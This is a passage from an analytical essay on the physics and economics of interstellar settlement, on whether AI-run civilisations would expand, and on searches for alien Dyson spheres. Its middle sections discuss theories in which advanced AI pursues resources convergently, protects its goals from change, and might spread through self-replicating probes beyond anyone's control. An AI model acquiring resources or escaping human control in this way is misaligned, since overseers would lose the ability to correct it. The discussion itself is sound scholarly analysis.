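Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that probes could leave directly from the Sun at their highest speeds, because the Milky Way contains much more dust than the space between galaxies. They suggest staging posts outside the galaxy. Tarsney also considers collisions the main limit on speed, although he thinks long, narrow probes could reduce the risk. At the speed he chooses, a tenth of the speed of light, a grain must be about 1,200 times heavier to do the same damage as at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

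AI cannot change the rocket formula either, so braking remains as hard as before. Better engineering might solve the problem of repair. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), a study of the limits physics sets on spacefaring civilisations, lists three ways for a craft to survive a very long flight: resisting damage, repairing itself or carrying spares, including whole duplicate craft. A trip of 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light takes a century. Engineers could simulate ageing and test individual parts under harsh conditions, but fully testing the design would take a century of flight.

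Removing crews also matters less in Tarsney's Space Opera scenario than in his Dyson Spheres scenario, because the value in Space Opera comes from human settlers. Machines could arrive first and build a home for the settlers, but people would still have to follow, or the machines would have to raise them from stored cells.

### Why exponential growth must end

Suppose civilisation uses every star within a distance R of Earth, and its frontier moves outwards at speed v. The volume of the sphere grows with the cube of R, so each year it increases by a fraction 3v/R. An economy that grows at rate g and already uses everything inside the sphere needs the sphere to grow at least as fast. That requires:

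R ≤ 3v/g

Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that human energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1975. At that rate, exponential growth can continue out to a radius of at most 150 light years if the frontier moves at the speed of light, or 15 light years if it moves at a tenth of that speed. About 50 stars lie within 15 light years of the Sun. The frontier reaches the limit after 150 years in both cases, because the time is 3/g years, where g is the annual growth rate, and doesn't depend on the frontier's speed.

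Faster growth ends sooner. If the economy doubles every year, g is 0.69 and the limit at the speed of light is 4.3 light years, barely beyond Proxima Centauri. At a tenth of the speed of light it is 0.43 light years, a tenth of the way there. An industrial explosion would therefore end in the solar system even if ships were ready to leave. Industry that had been doubling every year would then have to wait 42 years for its first new star. (Early growth would also be uneven, because stars differ so much in brightness. Proxima is very dim, while Sirius, at 8.6 light years, shines as brightly as about 25 Suns.)

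New colonies would start small and could grow exponentially until they had filled their own systems. This would prolong the exponential stage, but only within the region ships had already reached.

### How fast the frontier moves

The frontier moves more slowly than the ships if settlers stop to build. Its average speed is the length of each hop divided by the combined time for flight and construction. A hop of 10 light years at 10% of the speed of light takes 100 years. If the colony then needs 400 years to build the next ships, the frontier advances 10 light years every 500 years, or 2% of the speed of light. At any given date, the settled sphere has a fifth of the radius it would have had without the delay, and so contains 1/125 as many stars.

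Four hundred years is not an extreme assumption. Freitas's replicator would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. The table covers other hop distances and building times for ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

| Length of hop | Building time at each stop | Frontier speed, as a fraction of light speed | Settled stars, compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
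| 10 light years | 31 years | 0.076 | 44 per cent |
| 10 light years | 400 years | 0.02 | 0.8 per cent |
| 50 light years | 400 years | 0.056 | 17 per cent |
| 1,000 light years | 400 years | 0.096 | 89 per cent |

The 31 years in the first row is Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of how long it would take to dismantle Mercury. When hops are short and construction is slow, faster ships help little. Even ships travelling at the speed of light would raise the frontier speed in the second row only from 0.02 to 0.024. Faster construction would help much more, and this is where AI-run industry could make the greatest difference to interstellar settlement.

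Armstrong and Sandberg's plan largely avoids the delay by sending probes straight to their final targets. A distant galaxy takes no more fuel to reach than a near one, only more time, so two or three stages could settle every star within reach. Inside the Milky Way, a direct flight of 10,000 light years at a tenth of the speed of light would take 100,000 years, and one or two building delays of 400 years would make almost no difference. But the probe would have to keep working for the whole flight instead of for a century, and it would meet far more dust. A civilisation with unreliable probes would have to make shorter hops and accept the delays.

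Settlement could also be much slower than in any of these examples. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1981 estimate by William Newman and Carl Sagan that slow starships would take 50 million to a billion years to settle the galaxy's disc. Even the lower figure implies an average frontier speed of only about 0.26% of the speed of light. In Tarsney's model, that speed would lower the threshold for r from 0.000135 to about 0.000009, or one nullifying event every 115,000 years.

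### The whole curve

A civilisation that never stopped expanding would go through several kinds of growth. The dates below assume a frontier moving at a tenth of the speed of light, with no building delays.

| Region | Distance of the frontier | Years after the first ships leave | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | none | before departure | Exponential |
| Nearby stars | 4 to 1,000 light years | 42 to 10,000 | Cubic |
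| Disc of the Milky Way | 1,000 to 130,000 light years | 10,000 to 1.3 million | Closer to quadratic |
| Gap before the next large galaxy | up to 2.5 million light years | 1.3 to 25 million | Almost none |
| Other galaxies | up to 1.65 billion light years | 25 million to tens of billions | Uneven, then cubic |
| Beyond reach | 1.65 billion light years | never | None |

Growth slows to quadratic because the Milky Way is a thin disc. Once the sphere extends above and below most of the disc's stars, it gains many more only by expanding sideways. The curve then steepens as the frontier reaches the crowded centre, about 27,000 light years from the Sun, and flattens in the sparse outer regions. Small galaxies near the Milky Way add few stars, so the curve stays nearly flat until settlers reach the Andromeda galaxy.

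Ord regards a planet, a solar system and a galaxy as natural stopping points, because making better use of one seems much easier than moving up to the next. He estimates the power of the Milky Way's starlight at about 4 × 10³⁷ watts, and that of all reachable galaxies at a billion times more.

Beyond Andromeda, growth depends on where the nearest galaxy clusters are. On scales above about 300 million light years, matter is spread evenly enough for growth to become cubic again. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) models this stage as a sphere of settled galaxies that expands at constant speed until it meets another civilisation or the expansion of the universe stops it.

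The space between groups of galaxies is expanding faster and faster, so Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today can never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies are closer than that. A craft that keeps to a tenth of the speed of light can cover a tenth of the distance, 1.65 billion light years. A sphere of that radius holds a thousandth of the matter, or about 20 million galaxies. Half of the galaxies within reach would have settlers within 30 billion years, and 99 per cent within 100 billion. By about 150 billion years from now, not even light could leave the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including the Milky Way, that are bound together by gravity.

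The craft would have to refuel and speed up again many times, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, so those launched at half the speed of light get only about 4 billion light years. That is half as far as Ord's rule allows, so they can reach only an eighth as many galaxies.

These limits give a civilisation little reason to hurry. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of what light could reach. If AI brought the first launch forward by 1,000 years, the reachable volume would be larger by one part in 5 million. Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no such limit.

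### Where Tarsney's curve differs

Tarsney's equation leaves out the exponential stage. He models the Milky Way as a sphere, so growth is cubic all the way to the galaxy's edge. The number of settled stars then levels off for longer than in the table, doubling only after 55 million years. The equation also sets no limit on the frontier, which passes 1.65 billion light years after 16.5 billion years and keeps expanding.

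Near Tarsney's threshold for r, only two differences matter much, and they have opposite effects. The first is the density of stars, which is roughly 0.003 per cubic light year near the Sun, about 140 times his average for the galaxy. If this density falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 1,000 light years above or below the middle of the disc, and his other numbers stay the same, the longtermist grant beats the health grant when r is below about 0.00043. That threshold is equivalent to one nullifying event every 2,300 years, instead of one every 7,400.

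The second change is the building delay. On its own, lowering the frontier speed from 0.1 to 0.02 would reduce Tarsney's original threshold to 0.00004, or one event every 25,000 years. With both changes, the threshold is about 0.00013, almost exactly Tarsney's original figure. This match is a coincidence and depends on colonies taking 400 years to send out new ships. If they took 31 years, the threshold would be about 0.00035, or one event every 2,900 years.

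## Whether an AI-run civilisation would choose to expand

None of these growth curves applies unless someone decides to send the ships. A civilisation could build a Dyson swarm and stop there. The usual argument that an AI-run civilisation would go further has four premises:

1. More matter and energy would help with almost any goal.
2. Advanced agents act on reasons of that kind.
3. Only one group has to leave, because its descendants can do the rest.
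4. Nobody can prevent every departure.

Any reason for staying also has to last thousands of years to greatly reduce the value of lowering existential risk. In Tarsney's cubic growth model, at the threshold value of r (0.000135), delaying settlement by 5,100 years halves the value of L, his grant for reducing existential risk, and delaying it by 17,000 years cuts that value by 90%.

### How useful more resources are

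Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls a means convergent if it improves an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Acquiring resources is one of his examples, since an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into computers, defences, backups or new lives. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates the idea with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess, but which would still benefit from faster computers and from money for books and tutors. Most resources are in space, so Omohundro expects such systems to go there, and to hurry, because the first to arrive can keep others out.

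Bostrom extends the argument to agents with modest aims. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to defend the planet and calculate better ways of running it. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made them properly.

The paperclip example works only if the agent has nothing better to do and checking its work uses up nothing it cares about. Each check is worth much less than the one before, so even a slight dislike of using resources would soon make it stop. The home-planet example is weaker too, because an agent that cared only about Earth could get nearly everything it needed without leaving the solar system. The Sun supplies far more power than one planet could use, and a computer at Proxima Centauri would take about eight and a half years to answer a question from Earth.

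For agents that value something wherever it happens, such as happy lives or proofs of new theorems, a second star is as good as the first. The usefulness of resources therefore gives almost any ambitious agent a strong reason to build a Dyson swarm, but it is a strong reason to settle other stars mainly for agents whose goals have no limit and no fixed location.

An AI with many goals might well have at least one that is open-ended, meaning that it can never be completely satisfied. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, imagines a system with anything from a hundred to ten million strange preferences. More of the universe would help with any that are open-ended. If an AI had 100 preferences and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be over 99 per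 cent.

### Whether agents would act on these reasons

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro describes drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". They would be counteracted in an AI that did only what its owners asked, and whether it built starships would depend on the owners.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that the default tendency to acquire resources is as strong as Bostrom thinks. He uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, but he finds no reason to think it more likely than not to acquire resources. One objection is that resources are useful because of what they let an agent do later, and Gallow's models include no actions that are useful in this way. Random desires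 are also a poor guide to systems that companies train to finish long and difficult tasks. But his result does show that rationality alone doesn't imply a tendency to acquire resources, and that the premise needs some assumption about what advanced agents want.

Bostrom argues that impatience would not stop an agent from expanding if it discounts the future at a constant rate. Such an agent places almost no value today on either the rewards from a probe launched 100 million years from now or the resources needed to build it. Discounting shrinks both by the same factor, except that the rewards are discounted further for the time between building the probe and receiving them.

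The delay between launching a probe and benefiting from it can be long enough to deter an agent that discounts the future. Suppose a 10-kilogram probe travels at a tenth of the speed of light to a Sun-like star 10 light years away and takes 31 years to build a Dyson swarm there. Each year after that, the star supplies about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ times the energy of the launch. An agent that valued energy there as much as energy at home would find the trip worthwhile if it valued next year's benefits at more than about 72 per cent of this year's. Few people discount more steeply than that over decades. But a digital mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a human brain would experience 131,000 years before the swarm was complete. If it discounted by 1 per cent for each year it experienced, it would not send the probe.

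Impatience would therefore keep some very fast minds at home, but it would prevent expansion only if it affected every agent able to launch a probe. A slower or more patient mind could still send one.

### Whether one departure is enough

Suppose 1,000 groups can build starships, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of sending one in any given year. On average, one ship leaves every 1,000 years. The chance that none leaves in 5,100 years is 0.6 per cent, even though each group decides to stay in almost every year.

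Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, reasons similarly in his preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. He thinks it unlikely that every advanced civilisation would refuse to expand, because they need not share values and one exception could seed a large region. His argument is about separate alien civilisations and is weaker within a single civilisation, whose members have a common history and perhaps common laws. If all 1,000 groups took advice from copies of the same AI system, they might in effect make a single decision.

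The first group's descendants also have to keep founding settlements. If each settlement founds 0.9 others on average, a departure leads to an average of only ten settlements in total before the process dies out. Even with an average above one, expansion can still die out, because the first few settlements may happen to found too few others. The table assumes that the number of new settlements varies randomly around the average (a Poisson distribution).

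| New settlements founded by each one, on average | Chance that one departure eventually dies out | Chance that five separate departures all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 1.1 | 82 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 1.5 | 42 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| 2 | 20 per cent | 0.03 per cent |

Self-replicating probes could found a very high average number of new settlements from each star they settle, since the star would supply enough energy to launch millions of them. Human settlers might found fewer, because a colony that had spent centuries making one planet comfortable could easily lose interest in founding another. One departure from Earth is therefore probably enough for expansion to continue if machines do the settling and their makers want them to keep going, but this is much less certain if each generation has to choose again.

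### Competition and selection

Selection could eventually favour groups that continue to expand. In an online discussion, Robert Bradbury suggested that advanced life would come to prefer not to spread. The economist Hanson (2003) replied that evolution would override any such preference unless someone had unified control, because the groups that left the most descendants would come to outnumber the rest.

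Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, turns this into a model. Each colony grows for a while and then launches ships, most of which are lost on the way. Let x be the distance a ship travels, T the time from the founding of one colony to the founding of the next, and G the average number of new colonies that one colony's ships manage to found. Behaviour at the frontier settles on whatever gives:

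the largest x/T for which G is at least 1

Here x/T is the speed of the frontier. If a colony could found two others on average, some of its descendants could leave a little earlier or fly a little further, accept heavier losses and still replace themselves, so they would pull ahead. This continues until G, the average number of colonies each colony founds, is exactly 1, when colonies that accepted any more losses would no longer replace themselves. A frontier colony that launched 1,000 ships would then expect 999 to fail.

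Hanson's result assumes that colonies differ in their values and are free to act on them, that nobody can enforce ownership of unsettled stars, and that settlement continues for many generations. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that there may be few generations if probes fly directly to distant targets, as in his earlier work with Armstrong. Selection could then do little to change how settlers behave.

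Even if Hanson is right, the result might not resemble Tarsney's model. Hanson expects very few colonists to remain far behind the frontier and vast resources to be left unused. If only stars within 100 light years of the frontier were in use at any time, their number would grow with the square of time instead of the cube, and Tarsney's threshold would roughly halve, to about 0.00007. In a 1998 exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders and leave the interior of each region relatively untouched. Hanson doubted it would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model.

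Competition need not make anyone leave early. If industry doubles every year, settlers who wait one more year can spend twice as much on ships. In two versions of Hanson's model, colonists do best to stay until local growth slows. Sandberg gives a similar rule for improvements in technology. If L is the distance, v₁ the speed available now and v₂ the speed available after a delay of d years, it is worth waiting when:

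L/v₁ > d + L/v₂

Doubling a probe's speed from a tenth to a fifth of the speed of light cuts the trip to a star 10 light years away from 100 years to 50, so it is worth waiting up to 50 years for the faster probe. Sandberg therefore expects rational rivals to wait until their technology stops improving. The richer side can then send equally heavy probes to the same destinations at higher speed and claim them all by arriving first. He assumes that nobody could profit from attacking an occupied system, because the defenders could destroy its resources first. A weaker group that expected to lose this race would be tempted to launch early and in secret.

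In an interview for Forethought's podcast, Binder argued that competition makes a policy of low growth hard to sustain, because a country with robots would soon outgrow its neighbours. This argument applies well to factories on Earth and solar collectors in space, which quickly give their owners more power. It applies poorly to starships, because a colony 10 light years away, reached at a tenth of the speed of light, couldn't send back even a message until 110 years after launch. States that wanted an advantage over each other would fill the solar system first, and might never have a military or commercial reason to go further. Competition would therefore lead to interstellar settlement only if some of the competitors wanted to settle other star systems for its own sake.

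### Backups and quiet expansion

Some of them might want the stars as insurance. Omohundro notes that damage usually affects one place at a time, so an agent can protect itself by spreading out copies of itself or of its data. Ivliev expresses the case for interstellar backups as:

pV > c

Here p is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value of its survival and c is the cost of the backups. He expects c to be tiny, so he concludes that almost any risk would justify the backups.

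The formula leaves out two things. A backup may fail, and it may itself become dangerous, for example if a distant colony turns into an enemy. If s is the chance that the backup works when the civilisation needs it, and q is the added chance of destruction that it brings, the condition becomes:

(ps − q)V > c

When c is tiny, the decision depends almost entirely on whether ps is larger than q. We can't tell which is larger just from knowing that probes take few resources. Backups work well against dangers that affect a single place, such as an asteroid or a local war, but badly against a hostile AI that could follow them.

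Each new site a civilisation settles adds less protection against total loss than the one before. If each of three independent sites has a 10 per cent chance of destruction in some period, the chance of losing all three is one in 1,000. With ten sites, it is one in 10 billion. An agent that wanted only security could stop expanding after a few dozen stars.

A civilisation could protect itself against some threats without settling other star systems. Harry proposes safeguards against seven long-term threats to Earth, including collisions and the loss of its water, and argues that staying could be the more attractive way to survive. His safeguards address natural threats, not wars or AI failures. They also depend on self-replicating construction drones working on the dwarf planet Ceres, so a civilisation that carried out his plan would already have much of the technology it needed to leave.

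Ivliev expects backups to lead to what he calls quiet expansion. This becomes possible once a civilisation can maintain and extend industry beyond its home planet with little human involvement, a threshold he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. Reaching it takes six capabilities: AI that can plan over long periods, robots that build and repair, the use of local materials, the manufacture of critical parts off the planet, computers that run for centuries, and probes with a reasonable chance of reaching nearby stars. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away, but says nobody can predict the date with confidence.

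Ivliev's typical probe weighs 10 kilograms and travels at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much energy as humanity now uses in two seconds. Adding a nuclear fission rocket for braking would raise the launch mass by less than a third. If the probe had to weigh 500 tonnes, like the heaviest replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, it would need as much energy as humanity uses in 31 hours. He suggests one launch a year for 10,000 years, enough to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. If each successful probe made two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

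These small outposts would hold archives, instruments, genetic material and repair equipment, spend long periods switched off, and copy themselves only within limits set by their makers. In Tarsney's equation, each of their stars would count as settled and have the value of 300 million people in good health. But outposts with no inhabitants produce almost no welfare, however many there are. If one settled star in 10,000 had a full population and the rest had only machines, Tarsney's threshold would fall tenfold, to about 0.0000135. If none had any population, his steady state model would describe the value better, even though civilisation had reached most of the galaxy. The outposts would then matter mainly because they reduced r by allowing civilisation to recover from disasters at home.

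If digital minds have welfare, a civilisation could produce all the value Tarsney assumes at each star while using almost none of the star's energy. Running 300 million brain-equivalents on current chips would take about 3 terawatts, which is less than a hundred-trillionth of the Sun's output. Ivliev's outposts would add less value than the cubic growth model assumes because nobody lives in them.

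### Reasons to stay

Ivliev's paper is partly a reply to the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who argues that civilisations will leave more of their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would reject galactic expansion if the motives were mainly prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees that such an AI would reject building a galactic empire, but not that it would reject setting up backups of its civilisation elsewhere. On Popov's reasoning, a civilisation would stay at home only if it had no other motive to expand, and scientific curiosity would be reason enough to send a few probes.

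Signal delay is a more general obstacle. A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain would experience the eight-and-a-half-year wait for a reply from Proxima as 8,500 years. A society of such minds might find even a Dyson swarm uncomfortably large. Light takes about 13 minutes to cross a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun and return, which would feel like nine days to these minds. Delay makes distant colonies nearly useless for conversation, trade or joint research, but it matters much less to an agent that is content for a copy of itself to pursue the same goals alone.

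An agent that sends copies of itself to other stars must trust them. Colonies could change their values over thousands of years, and a founder's corrections would arrive years too late. This risk should be lower because software can copy itself exactly and because Bostrom expects advanced agents to protect their goals from change. Omohundro adds that each copy would still be surer of its own commitment than of the others'. A cautious founder could send probes that cannot replicate, or that shut down after a fixed time. Fear of losing control would therefore limit what cautious founders sent, but it would not deter a group that wanted to escape everyone else's control.

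Some people oppose settlement on moral grounds. The philosopher Phil Torres has warned of its consequences. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to him, agrees that any plan for the future should consider the danger of spreading suffering, but argues that his picture of colonies in permanent conflict with no ruler above them is largely flawed. Others might want to leave alien worlds untouched. Ivliev answers that probes could use airless bodies and study living planets from a distance, so respect for alien life would affect the choice of destinations more than the decision to expand.

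Moral restraint can last only if each generation passes it on and nobody who rejects it can leave. Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, thought selection might favour restraint, because aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves before they could settle the galaxy. That could happen, but every aggressive group would have to destroy itself before it sent out ships. Peaceful groups might also want to settle uninhabited star systems.

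### A ban on departures

A single authority could keep everyone at home without persuading them that staying was right, but it would need to control every launcher in the solar system. Bostrom calls an agent with no serious rivals a singleton, and lists reasons why one might decline to develop a technology. It might have no use for the technology, find it too expensive, hold a value that rules it out or have made a binding promise not to develop it. It might also fear its own collapse and so avoid technologies that would help rebels or make a later war worse. He is writing about technology in general, but the last reason applies well to starships, which would let opponents move beyond the authority's reach.

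Enforcement would be difficult. Supplying the energy of Ivliev's probe over a day would take about 520 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large power station. That much power is conspicuous on Earth today but would be trivial in a solar system full of industry. To have a 90 per cent chance of preventing every escape for 17,000 years, the authority would have to keep the yearly chance of an escape below about 1 in 160,000.

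An authority could stop some escapes, and Sandberg's rule for waiting can also be used to work out how long it has to respond. A probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take 1,000 years to reach a star 10 light years away. A pursuer travelling at 10 per cent would take 100 years, so the authority could discover the launch almost 900 years late and still get there first. Pursuit would be hopeless if the probe already travelled at close to the highest practical speed. An authority would therefore have to prevent fast launches, which need much more energy, but could deal with slow ones afterwards if it were willing to send its own machines to other stars.

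A lasting singleton with good surveillance might be able to prevent every departure, so the claim that nobody can is too strong. Divided governments almost certainly could not stop everyone from leaving. Whether any authority could last long enough depends on whether lock-in is possible, meaning a state in which values or institutions are very unlikely to change.

### Three kinds of decider

Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants behave in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. That era probably ends when the first fast ships leave, because after that, orders take years to arrive and colonies can ignore them. If AI-run industry grows as fast as Binder thinks possible, the era might begin within decades.

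Interstellar settlement is most likely if many independent groups, human or AI, can launch probes and none can stop the others. At least one group would probably want to settle other stars as an end in itself, and the weaker ones would have a reason to leave early. Given working probes, this is the firmest of the three predictions, but it would fail if the groups destroyed each other first or all had the same reason to stay. Good lives at each star are much less certain than settlement, because competition favours groups that spread quickly over groups that stop to build such lives.

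*AI with goals of its own.* Bostrom predicts that a superintelligence with no rivals would, for a very wide range of goals, spread in all directions with self-replicating probes. This is fairly convincing for open-ended goals that apply everywhere. An AI that was extremely impatient, or whose goals were local or easily satisfied, could stay within the solar system. Nobody knows what goals such a system would have, so the prediction is less firm than the one for many rivals, though expansion is still more likely. Bostrom warns that the reasoning becomes much more complicated if the AI suspects that other superintelligences exist. If it did expand, the galaxy might fill with machines whose activities have no value by human standards.

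If humans stay in charge and AI obeys them, expansion depends on politics and people's preferences, and general arguments about rational agents can't settle the question. Obedient AI would make starships cheap enough for small groups, but it would also make governments much better at stopping them. Humans would probably expand into the solar system to meet demand for energy, and would probably send a few interstellar probes out of curiosity and caution. Large populations around other stars are less certain, because people would have to want to live there or want digital minds to live there. Staying on Earth permanently would require a government to restrict both growth and launches for thousands of years.

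## What the absence of visible alien civilisations shows

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues over lunch where everybody was, meaning aliens. If civilisations often arise and usually expand, some should have started long before ours, and we should be able to see them or their machines. In 1975 Michael Hart built on this question to argue that, since nobody from elsewhere seems to be here, the galaxy contains no other civilisation. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) gives the usual estimates behind this argument, which are that even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in roughly 100 million years and that the galaxy is about 100 times older than that.

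His conclusion is only one of several possibilities. Let N be the number of civilisations that reached our stage early enough, and near enough, for us to notice what they did next. Let q be the fraction of them that expanded, and d the chance that we would notice one that did. The number we should expect to notice is:

N × q × d

If the product of the three quantities is 3, the chance of noticing no alien civilisations is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. Having noticed none therefore suggests that the product is below about 3, but it doesn't show which quantity is small.

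| Explanation | What is small | Bearing on our own future |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity: life or intelligence seldom arises | N | Little, because we are already past those steps |
| Distance in time: others began too late or too far away | N | Little |
| Early death: civilisations destroy themselves | q | Bad, because we may face the same dangers |
| Travel: other stars are too hard to reach | q | Suggests a plateau |
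| Choice: civilisations prefer to stay at home | q | Suggests a plateau |
| Invisibility: expansion leaves few signs | d | Little for whether we expand, more for how |

Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes expanding civilisations so rare. We may already have passed it, for example at the origin of life, or it may still be ahead of us. Some people would therefore regard the discovery of ancient life on Mars as bad news, because it would suggest that life starts easily and make it more likely that the filter is still to come.

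Explanations that rely on civilisations choosing to stay at home fail if even a few choose to expand. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) calls this weakness the monocultural fallacy. If 99.9 per cent of a million civilisations had stayed at home, 1,000 would still have expanded.

### Searches for waste heat

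Radio searches have found nothing, but they have covered only a tiny part of the possible signals and can find only civilisations that transmit. Infrared searches don't depend on transmission, because a civilisation that captures starlight must eventually give off the same amount of energy as heat. A structure at room temperature radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) describes a 2015 search of about 100,000 objects, most of them galaxies, in data from the infrared satellite WISE. The search made no detections and set only upper limits. These limits apply only to galaxies whose inhabitants capture at least 50 to 80 per cent of the starlight, because dusty galaxies also glow in the infrared. The search could have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light.

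Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, began with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years. They kept the 320,000 or so that the WISE infrared telescope had detected at 12 and 22 micrometres, and compared each with 220,745 models of a star behind a partial Dyson sphere. The modelled spheres covered at least a tenth of the star and had temperatures from 100 to 700 kelvin. About 11,000 stars fitted well. The team rejected most of these because they lay in dusty nebulae, had weak infrared signals or overlapped with other objects. Seven red dwarfs remained, and the project later added three more.

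Background galaxies now seem the best explanation for most of the ten Dyson sphere candidates. Radio observations had already revealed one behind candidate G. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked whether the infrared glow of the other nine candidates came from each star's exact position. They found strong evidence of a background object for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, ambiguous evidence for E, F, H and J, and no clear sign of one for D and I.

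Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope, which produces much sharper images than WISE. Each star appears about one arcsecond from a galaxy, too close for WISE to separate the two. At 15 micrometres, the star supplies only about 2 per cent of the light attributed to D and 10 per cent of that attributed to E. The older data had shown no sign of contamination in D, so the lack of any such sign in candidate I is only weak evidence that its light is uncontaminated.

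The project had expected such alignments to explain only a few of its candidates, because it applied the odds of an alignment only to stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at long wavelengths because there was a galaxy behind them. Applied to all 5 million stars, the same odds give about 60 alignments, although the project's other checks would have removed many of them. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) mentions another search, by Contardo and Hogg, that reported 54 candidates, which need the same kind of follow-up before they count as evidence of anything artificial.

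These results rule out a civilisation that has built Dyson swarms throughout the Milky Way, because nearly every star would show the excess heat. Isolated solar-system plateaus are much harder to rule out. An earlier Hephaistos paper, based on more than 100 million stars, found that at most about one star in 100,000 has a Dyson sphere of the types easiest to detect. Across the whole galaxy, that would still allow 2 million of them. None of these searches could detect the settlers in Tarsney's Space Opera scenario, because 300 million people living as we do would use less than a billionth of their star's light. The main evidence against such settlers in the Milky Way is that none have come here.

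A Dyson swarm could also be too cold for these searches to detect. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible from its energy would run its computers cold. *Slysh haloes* (2026) calculates that the waste heat would then shift towards submillimetre wavelengths, which are longer than those WISE observed. Small dormant probes of the kind that Ivliev describes would give off almost no heat.

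### How many civilisations to expect

The Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961, estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy we could detect now:

number = R × fₚ × nₑ × fₗ × fᵢ × f꜀ × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fₚ the fraction with planets and nₑ the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fractions of planets on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology appears. L is the number of years for which a civilisation remains detectable.

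Estimates of how many civilisations the galaxy contains usually multiply together one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this can make an empty galaxy seem far too unlikely. In their example, nine factors determine whether a star has a civilisation, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its average, 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then be expected to have 100, and the chance of it having none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer draws every factor at random for each of many simulated galaxies, about 21 per cent of them are empty. The average is still 100 because a few galaxies have very many civilisations.

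The real factors are far more uncertain than that, especially the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, where plausible values differ by many powers of ten. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use distributions that reflect this uncertainty and take the silence into account, they find a 53 to 99.6 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and a 39 to 85 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The ranges depend on how much of the galaxy one thinks searches have covered. Someone confident that life starts easily would get much lower probabilities.

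If civilisations were probably rare to begin with, the absence of visible ones is only weak evidence about whether ours will expand. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that it has had 1,000 civilisations like ours. Suppose also that two possibilities are equally likely: a tenth of such civilisations expand visibly, or none do. Seeing no other civilisations rules out only the case in which the galaxy has had 1,000 and a tenth of them expand. The probability that none expand rises from 50 to 53 per cent. If the chance that we are alone were instead 50 per cent, it would rise to 67 per cent.

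### Civilisations that expand and are still out of sight

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson and three colleagues, starts from a different puzzle, which is why humanity seems to have appeared so early. The universe is less than 14 billion years old, and many stars will shine for trillions of years. If evolution has to pass *n* very improbable steps to produce a civilisation, the chance of one appearing by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Hanson and his colleagues calculate that, on most assumptions, over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear later than we have.

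Hanson and his colleagues argue that new civilisations face a deadline. "Loud" civilisations expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy, which prevents new civilisations from arising there. A civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared early. Their model has only three parameters: the number of hard steps, the rate at which loud civilisations appear and the speed at which they expand. They estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

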